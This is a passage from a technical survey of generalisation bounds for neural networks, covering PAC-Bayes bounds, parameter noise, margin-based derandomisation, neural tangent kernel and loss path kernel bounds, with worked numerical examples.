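and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training set, for some small δ such as 0.05. The usual assumption is that the training examples and the new ones come independently from the same distribution. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, a bound above 1 is true but useless, and researchers call it vacuous.

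If the network were chosen without looking at the data, the complexity term would be about 0.005 for 50,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05. But training picks a network that suits the examples, so its low training loss may be partly luck, and the complexity term has to allow for all the other networks that training could have picked. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds do this with parameter noise. If a network keeps its low training loss when noise is added to its parameters, the data only had to determine those parameters roughly.

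### The PAC-Bayes bound

The bound uses two probability distributions over the parameters, a prior P that we must fix before seeing the training data and a posterior Q that may depend on the data in any way. The guarantee applies to a noisy network that draws new parameters from Q for every prediction. L(Q) is this network's average loss on new data, and L̂(Q) is its average loss on the training data.

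The complexity term depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average under Q of the logarithm of Q's density divided by P's. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and large if Q is concentrated where P has little probability. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, start from the following version, due to Maurer, for a loss between 0 and 1:

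kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ K, with K = (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ))/n.

Here kl(a‖b) is the same divergence for two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. It is always at least 2(a − b)², which gives the simpler bound

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √(K/2).

Now let Q be the trained network plus parameter noise, a Gaussian with variance σ² for every parameter, centred on the trained parameters w. Let P be a Gaussian with the same variance, centred on the starting parameters w₀. The divergence is then

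KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/2σ².

Without the confidence term log(2√n/δ), the complexity term is ‖w − w₀‖/(2σ√n). It gets smaller as the noise σ increases or the distance from the starting point w₀ decreases.

### Choosing the amount of noise

Noise also raises the training loss. Suppose the network has one output per input and the loss changes no faster than the prediction, as with the absolute error capped at 1. By the noise-variance identity, prediction i has variance σ²‖∇fᵢ‖² to first order, so noise moves it by σ‖∇fᵢ‖ or less on average. The mean of these values over the n inputs is at most their root mean square, σ√(trace(Θ)/n). To first order, then,

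L(Q) ≤ L̂(w) + σ√(trace(Θ)/n) + ‖w − w₀‖/(2σ√n),

where L̂(w) is the training loss without noise. The product of the last two terms does not depend on σ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at σ² = ‖w − w₀‖/(2√trace(Θ)), and the sum is then

√2 · ((trace(Θ)/n) · ‖w − w₀‖²/n)^¼.

If trace/n = 10, ‖w − w₀‖² = 20 and n = 50,000, the best σ is about 0.056, and each term is 0.18, for a total of 0.36. If the trace is ten times larger, the best σ drops to 0.032 and the total rises to 0.63. With σ kept at 0.056, the total would have been 0.74. The total at the best σ scales as the fourth root of the trace, so halving it requires a trace sixteen times smaller.

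The best σ depends on the trained network, but we must fix P beforehand. The standard solution is to choose a list of σ values in advance, apply the bound to each with a share of δ, and use whichever gives the best result. If each value is half the previous one, some value on the list is within a factor of √2 of the best σ, and the total is at most 6% too large. A list of 20 values adds log 20, or about 3, to the divergence. In the example, the divergence is about 3,160 and the confidence term is about 9, so neither the added 3 nor the confidence term matters much.

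The fourth root comes from the choice of loss. If the loss is instead half the squared error, again capped at 1, the noise adds only σ²·trace/(2n) to the loss of a network that fits its data exactly. In the same example, the best σ is 0.1 and the total is 0.15. This total grows with the cube root of the trace.

These totals use the linear approximation, so they show how the bound behaves but are not guarantees for a real network. A valid guarantee requires measuring the training loss with the noise actually added to the parameters.

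### Where λ_max comes in

The trace equals λ_max times the effective rank, so the total is also

√2 · ((λ_max/n) · effective rank · ‖w − w₀‖²/n)^¼.

A small λ_max therefore does not make the bound small if the effective rank is large. For example, two kernels with trace/n = 10 both give a total of 0.36, even if λ_max/n is 9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Halving only the top eigenvalue lowers the total to 0.31 for the first kernel and leaves it at 0.36 for the second. So λ_max controls this bound only when one eigenvalue dominates the trace.

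Even then, a large λ_max is not necessarily bad. In lazy training with a fixed initial residual, multiplying Θ by a constant divides the squared distance the parameters must move by the same constant, so the trace of Θ times the squared distance does not change. The bound then depends on how well the targets align with the leading eigenvectors, which is the starting point for other guarantees.

A more serious qualification is that the noise need not be equal in all directions. In the first kernel, we can make the noise ten times smaller along Jᵀv, the parameter direction that belongs to the top eigenvector v, and leave it unchanged elsewhere. For Gaussians this adds ½(0.01 − 1 + log 100), or about 1.8, to a divergence in the thousands. The top eigenvalue then contributes 0.09 instead of 9 to the average variance per unit of σ², and after adjusting σ the total falls from 0.36 to 0.20. One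 very sensitive direction can therefore be handled with little added divergence, but doing the same along 10,000 directions would add about 18,000, enough by itself to push the complexity term above 0.4.

Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, built a bound on this idea. They add less noise to parameters along which the loss curves sharply, as measured by the diagonal entries of the Hessian. Entries below 1/σ² add nothing to the bound's curvature term, and an entry a hundred times this threshold adds log 100, or about 4.6. In trained networks, only a few entries exceeded the threshold. When they replaced more of the labels with random ones, both the curvature term and the parameters' distance from their starting point increased, although the training error stayed at zero. They did not measure λ_max, but their formula implies that a single sharp direction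 also enters the bound through the logarithm of its curvature if the noise can adapt.

### Bounds below one for real networks

For many years, the bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples were vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, got values well below 1 by using gradient descent to minimise the bound. They first trained fully connected ReLU networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. Starting from the trained weights, they then adjusted the centre of the noise, a separate noise variance for each parameter and the variance of the prior to reduce the bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights instead of zero, and estimated the noisy network's training error from 150,000 draws of the noise.

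| Network | Parameters | Divergence | Noisy training error | Noisy test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| One hidden layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 1.352 |

The bound distinguishes networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels, which no bound based only on network size can do. But it is about five times the actual test error, and it applies only to the noisy network. Without noise, the networks trained on true labels had test errors below 0.02.

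When a network is trained on such a bound with σ fixed, the divergence penalises distance from the starting parameters. Clerico and Guedj (2023), in *A note on regularised NTK dynamics with an application to PAC-Bayesian training*, proved that Θ stays constant in the infinite-width limit even with this penalty, which pulls each output back towards its starting value. Under squared loss, the penalty leaves the largest relative errors along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, as weight decay does in the theory of Pracher and colleagues. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Demystify Optimization and Generalization of Over-parameterized PAC-Bayesian Learning*, reach a similar result for wide two-layer networks in which training also adjusts the noise levels. Training then yields ridge regression with a kernel built from the derivatives with respect to the means and the noise levels.

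### Removing the noise

People use networks without parameter noise, so a guarantee for the noisy network does not directly apply to the network they use. One way to transfer the guarantee to the noiseless network uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A network misclassifies an example when its margin on that example is zero or negative.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, choose σ so small that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score on every possible input by less than γ/4. They then keep only the draws of noise for which this is true, which costs little. Any margin now changes by less than γ/2, and the argument takes three steps:

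1. If the noise-free network gets a new example wrong, the noisy network's margin on that example is below γ/2.
2. The PAC-Bayes bound limits how often this happens on new data by how often it happens on the training data, plus the complexity term.
3. If the noisy network's margin on a training example is below γ/2, the noise-free network's margin there is below γ.

The noise-free network's error rate on new data is at most the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less, plus a complexity term.

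To find a suitable σ, Neyshabur and colleagues proved that perturbing the weight matrices of a ReLU network by small matrices Uᵢ moves the outputs by at most

e·B·Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖ ∏ₖ≠ᵢ ‖Wₖ‖,

where B is the greatest length of an input and the norms are largest stretching factors. The same products of all layers but one appear in the upper bound on λ_max for linear networks. They first rescale the layers so that all these norms are equal, which leaves the function alone and protects the bound against the rescaling of whole layers.

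Because the proof must cover every possible input, it allows only very small noise. Suppose a network has three layers of 600 units, each layer has a norm of 2, the inputs have length at most 1, and the margin is 1. The proof then allows a σ of about 0.00003, roughly 2,000 times smaller than in the worked example. Even if the squared length of all the weights is only 20, the complexity term is about 2,000. Neyshabur and colleagues note that the numerical bounds of Dziugaite and Roy are much tighter. The formula is more useful for showing which properties of the weights matter than for guaranteeing how well a particular network generalises.

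Banerjee and colleagues bound the probability that noise changes a margin substantially, rather than the worst case over inputs. This leaves an extra term that shrinks as the margin grows but does not shrink with more data. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) does not use margins. It starts from the exact correction needed when the noise is removed, which is the difference between the noise's effect on the loss on new data and its effect on the loss on training data.

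For a smooth loss, the change in loss on one input is bounded by two terms, one proportional to the shift in the average output and the other to the total variance of that input's outputs. To first order, this variance is σ² times the input's share of the trace, so here too the bound depends on the trace, and λ_max does not appear separately. The final penalty also involves the second derivatives of the outputs, and it shrinks as 1/√n. This bound applies to the training loss itself, whereas a network cannot be trained directly on a count of small margins. But the bound uses upper limits on the trace over all networks within a fixed radius, which may be much larger than the trace of the trained network. The proof also needs outputs that are twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU.

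### What has become tighter since 2025

Some of the looseness comes from the step between K and the final number. In Dziugaite and Roy's first network, K is about 0.094 and the noisy training error is 0.028. Solving the kl inequality exactly gives their bound of 0.161, but the square-root version gives 0.245. García-Pérez and colleagues proved that

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + K + √(2L̂(Q)K),

which gives 0.195 here, compared with 0.241 for a formula often used in training. They also showed how to compute the gradient of the exact solution, so that one can train on it directly. With these methods they obtained non-vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10 without using any of the training data to choose the prior. Priors chosen with the help of some of the data give tighter values, but on CIFAR-10 the posterior then hardly moves away from the prior, and the method amounts to holding out a test set.

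The bound can also be loose because rescaling a network's weights can greatly change the divergence without changing the function. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* therefore searches for the rescaling with the smallest divergence. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, there is exactly one best rescaling, and adjusting one neuron at a time converges to it. In fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the divergence typically fell about fourfold and the bound about twofold, as expected from the bound's square-root dependence on the divergence. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous.

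Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, use the margin argument but let the noise differ between directions. They use a "sensitivity matrix" for each layer to describe how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights, and choose the noise that minimises the divergence while keeping the outputs within the margin. The resulting bounds match or improve on earlier ones for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks.

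The smallest recent bounds come from a method that does not use weight noise to measure complexity. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) puts the prior on distributions of data, so the number of parameters does not appear in the bound. Its bounds were at most 10.3% for six architectures. For the deep convolutional networks they were between 8.8% and 9.4%, while the test errors were between 0.8% and 1.0%.

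A held-out test set still gives a much tighter guarantee than a PAC-Bayes bound. Dziugaite and Roy calculated that with 10,000 test images, the guaranteed upper limit on the true error is only about half a percentage point above the measured error. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) also describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. The main reason to study these bounds is to learn why a network generalises.

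### Noise that exists only in the proof

Another family of bounds uses the mutual information I between the final parameters and the training set. I measures how much the parameters reveal about the data, and is zero if the two are independent. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected generalisation gap is at most √(I/(2n)), so I replaces the divergence in the PAC-Bayes bound. This guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it concerns the average over training sets instead of the particular one we have.

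For ordinary SGD, the information I can be very large or infinite, since the exact final parameters may reveal a lot about the data. Adding noise at every step would hide some of this information, but it would also make the network fit worse. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add the noise only in the proof. They define a second path that takes the same steps as the real one, with gradients computed at the real parameters, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² at each step. They bound the information in the end point of this noisy path, then add a term to account for the difference between the two end points.

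The information leaked at each step is at most of order η²/σ² times the sum of the variance of the batch gradient around the population gradient and the amount the population gradient changes under the noise accumulated so far. This has the same form as the divergence between two Gaussians, in which the squared distance between the means is divided by the noise variance. The term added at the end is the difference between the changes in loss that the accumulated noise causes on new data and on training data, which reappears in the work of Lemire Paquin and colleagues.

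The choice of σ is again a compromise, because more noise hides more information but makes the final correction larger. Under squared loss, the kernel's contribution to that correction is half the accumulated variance times the difference in trace/n between new and training inputs. This contribution is zero if the network is equally sensitive on both, as Arpit's networks nearly were when they had enough data. A network can then be very sensitive to parameter noise without needing a large correction, provided the residuals' contribution to the loss change is also similar on the two sets.

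Neu and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their result. With small batches and one pass through the data, their bound for smooth losses shrinks with n only if the step size is much smaller than the usual 1/√n. In its simplest form, the bound also grows with the number of parameters. It predicts that larger batches improve generalisation, but in practice they often worsen it. It also does not explain why SGD should find parameters at which the bound is small.

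They also had to fix the noise levels in advance. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets the imaginary noise depend on the earlier steps of the run, so it can be smaller in directions that have proved sensitive. But the shape of the noise then carries information about the training data too, so the bound needs an extra term. That term disappears if the noise schedule does not depend on the data.

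## How do guarantees change when the kernel itself is learned?

If Θ stays fixed during training, we can bound the test error before training starts, using only the inputs, the targets and the kernel. The bound depends on how the targets line up with the eigenvectors of Θ, not on the overall size of the eigenvalues. If training changes Θ, the new kernel depends on the training labels, and the argument behind the bound fails. More recent bounds therefore track the kernel throughout training.

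### The bound for a fixed kernel

In lazy training, the output on an input x is linear in the parameters, so if it starts at zero, it equals ∇f(x)·(w − w₀). Fitting the targets exactly then requires J(w − w₀) = y. Gradient flow finds the shortest parameter change that satisfies this equation, which has squared length yᵀΘ⁻¹y.

The guarantee covers every function that a move of this length or less could produce. It uses the Rademacher complexity of this set of functions, which measures how closely the best function for each random assignment of 1 and −1 to the n inputs matches those signs, on average. If the set contains a close match for almost any assignment, a low training loss is weak evidence of learning. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) proves bounds on test error using this quantity.

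For moves of length at most B, the best match to signs sᵢ comes from moving along Σ sᵢ∇fᵢ, and its value is B‖Σ sᵢ∇fᵢ‖/n. The signs are independent, so the cross terms average out and the complexity is at most B√trace(Θ)/n. Setting B² = yᵀΘ⁻¹y gives

√(yᵀΘ⁻¹y · trace(Θ))/n.

For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction, the generalisation gap is at most twice this expression plus a small confidence term. B depends on the labels, so one has to try a list of values fixed in advance, as with σ in PAC-Bayes bounds. The trace times the squared distance moved, which is the product under the root, also appeared in the PAC-Bayes calculation.

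*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves such a bound for ReLU networks in which gradient descent trains only the first layer. The inputs have length one, so every diagonal entry of the infinite-width kernel is ½ and its trace is n/2. The bound is √(2yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n), which is twice the expression above with this trace. It does not depend on the width, but the convergence theorem behind it requires a width of order n⁶/λ_min⁴, where λ_min is the kernel's smallest eigenvalue and n⁶ is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 examples.

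### When a larger λ_max helps

As in the PAC-Bayes calculation, multiplying Θ by a constant leaves the bound unchanged, because the two factors scale in opposite ways. If λ_max grows while the other eigenvalues stay the same, the effect depends on the targets. The table gives the product under the root for two inputs:

| Eigenvalues | Targets along the top eigenvector | Targets 3 and 1 | Targets along the other eigenvector |
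|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 1.11‖y‖² | 2.89‖y‖² | 10‖y‖² |
| 99 and 1 | 1.01‖y‖² | 20.8‖y‖² | 100‖y‖² |

In the middle column, the growth makes the bound much worse even though four fifths of the squared length of the targets 3 and 1 lies along the top eigenvector. The remaining fifth is as hard to fit as before, while the trace has risen tenfold. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product is smallest when each eigenvalue is proportional to the size of the target's component along its eigenvector. For these targets, the best ratio of the top eigenvalue to the second is 2 to 1. If only 1% of the squared length lay along the second eigenvector, the best ratio would be only about 10 to 1.

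Many networks have a nearly uniform top eigenvector, which does not help the bound when the labels are balanced. For example, if the kernel has 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere, and half of the 1,000 inputs have the label 1 and half −1, the labels have no component along the top eigenvector and the bound is about 4.5. Subtracting the mean output removes the top eigenvalue of 4,001 and lowers the bound to 2.0. Both bounds are vacuous because the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, so the labels cannot align with a direction that has a larger eigenvalue than the rest.

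Alignment can reduce the product only so far, because yᵀΘ⁻¹y is at least ‖y‖²/λ_max, so the product is at least ‖y‖² times the effective rank. With 1,000 labels, each 1 or −1, the bound can be below 1 only if the effective rank is below 250.

The bound is not useful for random labels. The average of yᵀΘ⁻¹y over such labels is the trace of Θ⁻¹, and the product of the traces of Θ and Θ⁻¹ is at least n². The root-mean-square value of the bound is therefore at least 2 for any kernel fixed in advance.

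On two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues found that true labels aligned much more closely with the top eigenvectors than random labels did, and their bound clearly separated true labels from random ones. The same alignment explains why networks fit true labels faster than random ones.

A simpler formula also circulates. Mysore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Neural Tangents and Infinite-Width Networks*, give the test error as at most

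Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²/λᵢ + ε,

where ε stands for finite-width and random effects. They present this as background, with citations, and do not prove it. If f is the trained output, it cannot hold in general with a small ε, because the sum is zero for any network that fits its training data, even with random labels. If f is the starting output, the sum resembles yᵀΘ⁻¹y, but without the trace and the division by n. Multiplying Θ by 100 would then divide the sum by 100 without changing the fitted predictions. The formula is therefore no evidence that a larger λ_max improves generalisation.

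### Why a trained kernel cannot take the fixed kernel's place

The fixed-kernel bound does not apply to Θ computed after training. Bartlett and Mendelson's theorem requires a set of functions fixed before anyone sees the data, and the trained kernel defines a set already fitted to the training labels. Using the trained Θ would often make the bound look better, because training often turns the top eigenvector towards the targets.

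The supposed bound can be small even when a network learns nothing that generalises. Suppose each input has a single 1 in its own coordinate, there are far more coordinates than examples, and the labels are random. Nothing learned from one example then applies to any other. The network is a deep version of the earlier f(x) = a(w·x), with D − 1 factors in place of a, and it is trained from small weights of equal size in every layer. Once it fits its labels, the top eigenvector of Θ points along y, and λ_max is D times each of the other eigenvalues. The product under the root is then n(n + D − 1)/D, so the supposed bound is about 2/√D.

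With 16 layers and many examples, the trained kernel gives an error bound of 0.5. This bound is false, because the network outputs almost exactly zero on new inputs and its absolute error is 1 every time. The starting kernel gives a bound of about 2, which is true but too loose to be useful.

One way to keep the bound valid is to learn the kernel on one half of the data, then fit it to the other half and apply the bound there. This guarantee covers the kernel's predictions but not those of the network that produced it. Jiang and colleagues computed yᵀΘ⁻¹y from kernels trained on the same labels, so the decreases they measured at the edge of stability do not by themselves tighten a valid bound.

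### A kernel for the whole path

The final kernel has a second problem, which is that a network that has learned features is usually not the function that its final kernel would fit. In 2023, Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels*, got round this with a kernel that accumulates over training. Write z for an example together with its target, and ℓ(w, z) for its loss. The loss path kernel up to time T is

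K(z, z′) = ∫₀ᵀ ∇ℓ(w(t), z)·∇ℓ(w(t), z′) dt.

It is large and positive for two examples if training on one would have kept lowering the loss on the other. Under gradient flow, the loss on any example changes at the rate −(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(w, z)·∇ℓ(w, zᵢ). Integrating over time gives

ℓ(w_T, z) = ℓ(w₀, z) − (1/n) Σᵢ K(z, zᵢ).

This is exact for any differentiable network, however much Θ changes. The earlier kernel bounds covered only very wide, fully connected networks at the end of training.

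K still depends on the training set, so the 2023 bound allows for every kernel that any training set could produce. This makes the bound valid but hard to compute, since it involves a maximum over infinitely many kernels. It also has a term for the variation among those kernels, which can grow as fast as n². Even so, the bound was 55 times tighter than an existing NTK bound in one comparison.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, replaced the maximum by a stability argument. If swapping one training example barely changes the trained parameters, different training sets produce similar path kernels, and the kernel from the actual run can stand in for the others. With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is then at most

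Γ + ε + 3√(log(4n/δ)/2n).

The main term is

Γ = (2/n) · √(L(w₀) − L(w_T)) · √(Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓ(w_t, zᵢ)‖² dt),

where L is the training loss. One can compute Γ from the training data alone, but only after the run. The form matches the fixed-kernel bound, with the square root of the drop in loss in place of the distance B, and the trace of K in place of the trace of Θ.

### How the NTK enters the path bound

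For the squared loss ½r² on each example, the squared length of the loss gradient on example i is rᵢ²Θᵢᵢ. Γ therefore adds up the diagonal entries of Θ over time, each weighted by the remaining squared error on that example. Kernel growth after the network has fitted its data adds nothing to Γ.

Uniform growth of the kernel during training does not change Γ either. If Θ doubles, the residual decays twice as fast, and the integral stays the same. In the solvable two-layer model with a single input, Γ is always twice the drop in loss, whether λ stays at 2 or rises a hundredfold. Γ can change when the kernel's strength along some directions changes relative to others.

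Chen and colleagues also give a version in terms of λ_max. Suppose that throughout training no eigenvalue of Θ exceeds λ_max or falls below λ_min, and let r₀ be the starting residual. Then

Γ ≤ √((2λ_max/λ_min) · (‖r₀‖²/n) · (1 − e^(−2λ_min·T/n))).

They conclude that a network generalises better when the ratio λ_max/λ_min is small, but the formula is too loose to give this conclusion much support. If the labels are 1 and −1 and the outputs start at zero, ‖r₀‖²/n is 1, and after long training the right-hand side is at least √2 for every kernel.

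λ_max appears in the inequality only because it is an upper limit on the diagonal entries Θᵢᵢ. The inequality still holds if the largest diagonal entry replaces λ_max. For the kernel with 5 on the diagonal, 4 elsewhere and 1,000 inputs, this lowers the final value from about 89 to 3.2. So the formula is not evidence that a large λ_max harms generalisation.

If the kernel is fixed and the outputs start at zero, the path bound gives

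Γ ≤ √(Θ_max · yᵀΘ⁻¹y) · ‖y‖/n,

where Θ_max is the largest diagonal entry. With equal diagonal entries and labels of 1 and −1, this is the fixed-kernel expression again, without the factor of two.

### What stability requires

The theorem assumes that the loss on every example lies between 0 and 1, that the loss changes at a rate of at most M as the parameters move, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β. Even f = uv satisfies such conditions only while its weights stay within a bounded region.

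Under these assumptions, swapping one example moves the parameters by at most 2Mt/n after time t if the training loss is convex. Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which the limit is

(2M/βn)(e^(βt) − 1).

The exponential is a serious weakness. In one of Cohen and colleagues' networks the sharpness reached 200, so β would have to be at least 200. After ten steps at their step size of 0.01, βt is 20 and the exponential is about 500 million.

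Chen and colleagues limit the size of ε by combining stability with Rademacher complexity. For a non-convex loss, ε is at most of order e^(T/2)/n^(3/4), up to logarithms and with β treated as a constant, and it is also at most of order √(T/n). If T stays fixed as n grows, ε is smaller than the confidence term. If T grows in proportion to n, ε no longer shrinks and the guarantee is empty.

### A case where the learned kernel wins

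Chen and colleagues worked out Γ for one feature-learning problem. The inputs have d independent Gaussian coordinates, and the target is a function of the input along a single hidden direction, plus noise. A two-layer network first learns the direction and then the output weights.

The difficulty depends on the degree s of the lowest-order non-constant part of the target function. With a suitable amount of regularisation, Γ tends to zero once the number of examples n grows faster than d^(s/2+2), up to logarithms. A fixed kernel needs about d^p examples to learn a polynomial of degree p. For a target with s = 1 and p = 5, the threshold is d^2.5 examples, compared with about d⁵ for a fixed kernel.

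The advantage does not hold for every target. For a purely quadratic target, s and p are both 2, and the path bound requires more than d³ examples, while a fixed kernel needs only about d². The guarantee is weaker here, but the network may still learn from fewer examples than the bound requires, since Kumar and colleagues' networks could learn a quadratic target from a number of examples proportional to d.

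### The path bound on CIFAR-10

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 400 hidden units to tell cats from dogs, using 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and full-batch gradient descent. Γ rose and then levelled off, as the true generalisation gap did. An older bound based on the norms of the weights came to 12,557 for the same network. When the researchers replaced more of the labels with random ones, Γ and the gap both increased. Noisy labels keep the gradients large for longer, which would explain the increase.

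Γ also tracked the gap in a ResNet-18 trained by SGD on all of CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues suggest using Γ to decide, without any test data, when to stop training.

These comparisons involve only Γ, which is one part of the guarantee. For SGD, the remainder is of order T/√n, where T is the number of batches. With n = 50,000 images, √n is about 224, and one epoch with batches of 128 takes 391 batches. Constants aside, the remainder exceeds 1 before the end of the first epoch. The ResNet result is good evidence that gradient norms along the training path carry information about the generalisation gap, but it doesn't come with a useful guarantee.

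### Signal channel and reservoir

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, also follow the changing kernel, but they ask which parts of the training error can affect test predictions at all. They start with the sequence of kernels recorded during a completed run. For any direction h in the space of training outputs, one can calculate how much loss these kernels would have removed if the initial derivative of the loss had pointed along h. This amount has the form hᵀWh, where the matrix W summarises the run.

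Directions with hᵀWh = 0 form the reservoir, where training removed no loss. The directions at right angles to the reservoir form the signal channel. The name "signal channel" is a little misleading, because the channel contains everything the network has begun to fit, including noise.

For a fixed kernel and squared loss, the eigenvalues of W are

(n/2)(1 − e^(−2λᵢT/n)).

In the two-input example, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the two directions' weights in the channel, 1 − e^(−λt), are 0.59 and 0.10 at time 0.1, and 1.00 and 0.63 at time 1. A large λ_max makes its direction's weight grow quickly, but every direction with a positive eigenvalue has some weight as soon as training starts, and all these weights approach 1.

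Litman and Guo proved that error in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction, because it produces no gradient in the parameters at any point in the run, and the test outputs can change only if the parameters do. For directions in which training removed a little loss, the effect on test outputs is at most a constant times the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue of W.

However, error in the reservoir also stays in the training residual. A network that fits every noisy label exactly has no noise left in its reservoir, so this result cannot explain why such a network generalises. If Θ has no zero eigenvalues, there is no exact reservoir.

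Litman and Guo rely on small batches to handle noise inside the channel. A real pattern pushes the parameters the same way in every batch, so its effect on test outputs grows in proportion to training time T. The random differences between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only as √(ηT/B), where B is now the batch size. Label noise does not cancel between batches, because the same labels recur every epoch, but its effect is smaller than that of a real pattern by a factor of about √n. The √n factor requires another stability assumption, that replacing two training examples changes the relevant gradients by at most order 1/n.

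### An exact relation between training and test outputs

Under squared loss and gradient flow, Litman and Guo proved that

change in test outputs = A × change in training outputs,

for a matrix A that they construct from the kernels along the path. The kernel does not have to stay close to its starting value. If some initial error leads to no net change in the training outputs, it has removed no loss, so the parameters have not responded to it and neither have the test outputs. The training change therefore determines the test change.

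With a fixed kernel, A is the matrix of ordinary kernel regression. In the two-input example, the new input (1, 1) is a third of the sum of the training inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its prediction is always a third of the sum of the two training predictions. With targets 3 and 1, it ends at 4/3.

When the kernel is learned, the relation describes a completed run but puts no limit on its test error. For any single run, some matrix maps the change in training outputs to the change in test outputs. The theorem also shows that the same A works for every initial error propagated through the recorded kernels. But in a network that learns features, different labels would have produced different kernels, so A does not predict the result of training on those labels. Computing A also requires the gradients at the test inputs throughout the run.

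Litman and Guo checked the relation in a run where the kernel changed a lot. The predicted changes in test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes and a relative error of 0.165. The theorem is exact for gradient flow, so the error presumably comes from finite steps and numerical approximation.

The kernel's drift, measured as ‖Θ(t) − Θ(0)‖/‖Θ(0)‖, peaked at 4.8 and settled at 2.4, where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. These values bound λ_max, because ‖Θ(0)‖ is the starting λ_max and, since Θ has no negative eigenvalues, a drift of more than 1 can come only from growth. λ_max therefore rose to between 4.8 and 5.8 times its starting value at the peak, then fell to between 2.4 and 3.4 times by the end. These figures come from one run, so they don't establish how much λ_max typically grows.

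### What the training kernel leaves undetermined

Litman and Guo also proved that a record of training cannot determine test behaviour without further assumptions. Suppose a term ψ(x)φ(w) is added to a trained network's output, where ψ is zero at every training input but not at some new input, and φ changes during training. The modified network has the same training outputs, gradients at the training inputs and Θ at every moment, and therefore the same λ_max, but its prediction on the new input changes by a different amount.

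This does not contradict the path bound, because the construction chooses ψ after seeing the training inputs, whereas Chen and colleagues fix the network before drawing the examples at random. But the construction does show that a guarantee based on λ_max must also rely on either random sampling or limits on how sharply the network can vary between inputs.

Litman and Guo take the second route in a further theorem, which does bound the test error. It assumes squared loss, inputs on a low-dimensional surface, and a network and a target that vary smoothly along that surface. The bound is a multiple of the training error plus a term that shrinks with the largest gap between the training inputs. With n training inputs on a surface of dimension k, that gap shrinks only as n^(−1/k), so doubling the data halves it when k is 1 but reduces it by about 7% when k is 10. The second term also depends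 on the smoothness of the gradients over the whole surface, accumulated during training, which the training inputs alone do not determine.

### Off-diagonal entries and new examples

One of their results does look ahead, though only by a single step. Leave one example out of a batch of B, take a gradient step on the rest, and measure how much the loss on the missing example falls. For squared loss, the average improvement per unit of step size is, to first order,

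(1/(B(B − 1))) Σ rᵢΘᵢₖrₖ, summed over all pairs i ≠ k.

If the batch is fresh, this is an unbiased estimate of the improvement on new data. The sum omits the diagonal entries because they measure only how each example affects itself.

In the two-input example, with outputs starting at zero, targets of 2 and 2 give an improvement of 16. Targets of 1 and −1 give −4, so a step on either example makes the other worse. The first pair of targets lies along the top eigenvector, and the second lies along the other eigenvector. A large λ_max from large off-diagonal entries therefore helps with new examples only if their errors follow the pattern of the top eigenvector.

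Litman and Guo used this estimate to modify the Adam optimiser so that it updates a parameter only if the square of its average gradient over the batch exceeds the gradient's variance between examples divided by B − 1. With this change, a small transformer trained on division modulo 97 reached 95% accuracy on held-out examples after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW. This result is encouraging for the optimiser, but it does not test the bound on test error.

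### Bounds that differ from one trained network to the next

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid both the path and the assumption of stability. Their bound holds for all possible weights of a fully connected network at once, but its size depends on the weights that training has found. Up to constants and logarithms, and with some simplification, the generalisation gap is at most

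√((1/n) Σₗ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) · rₗ₋₁),

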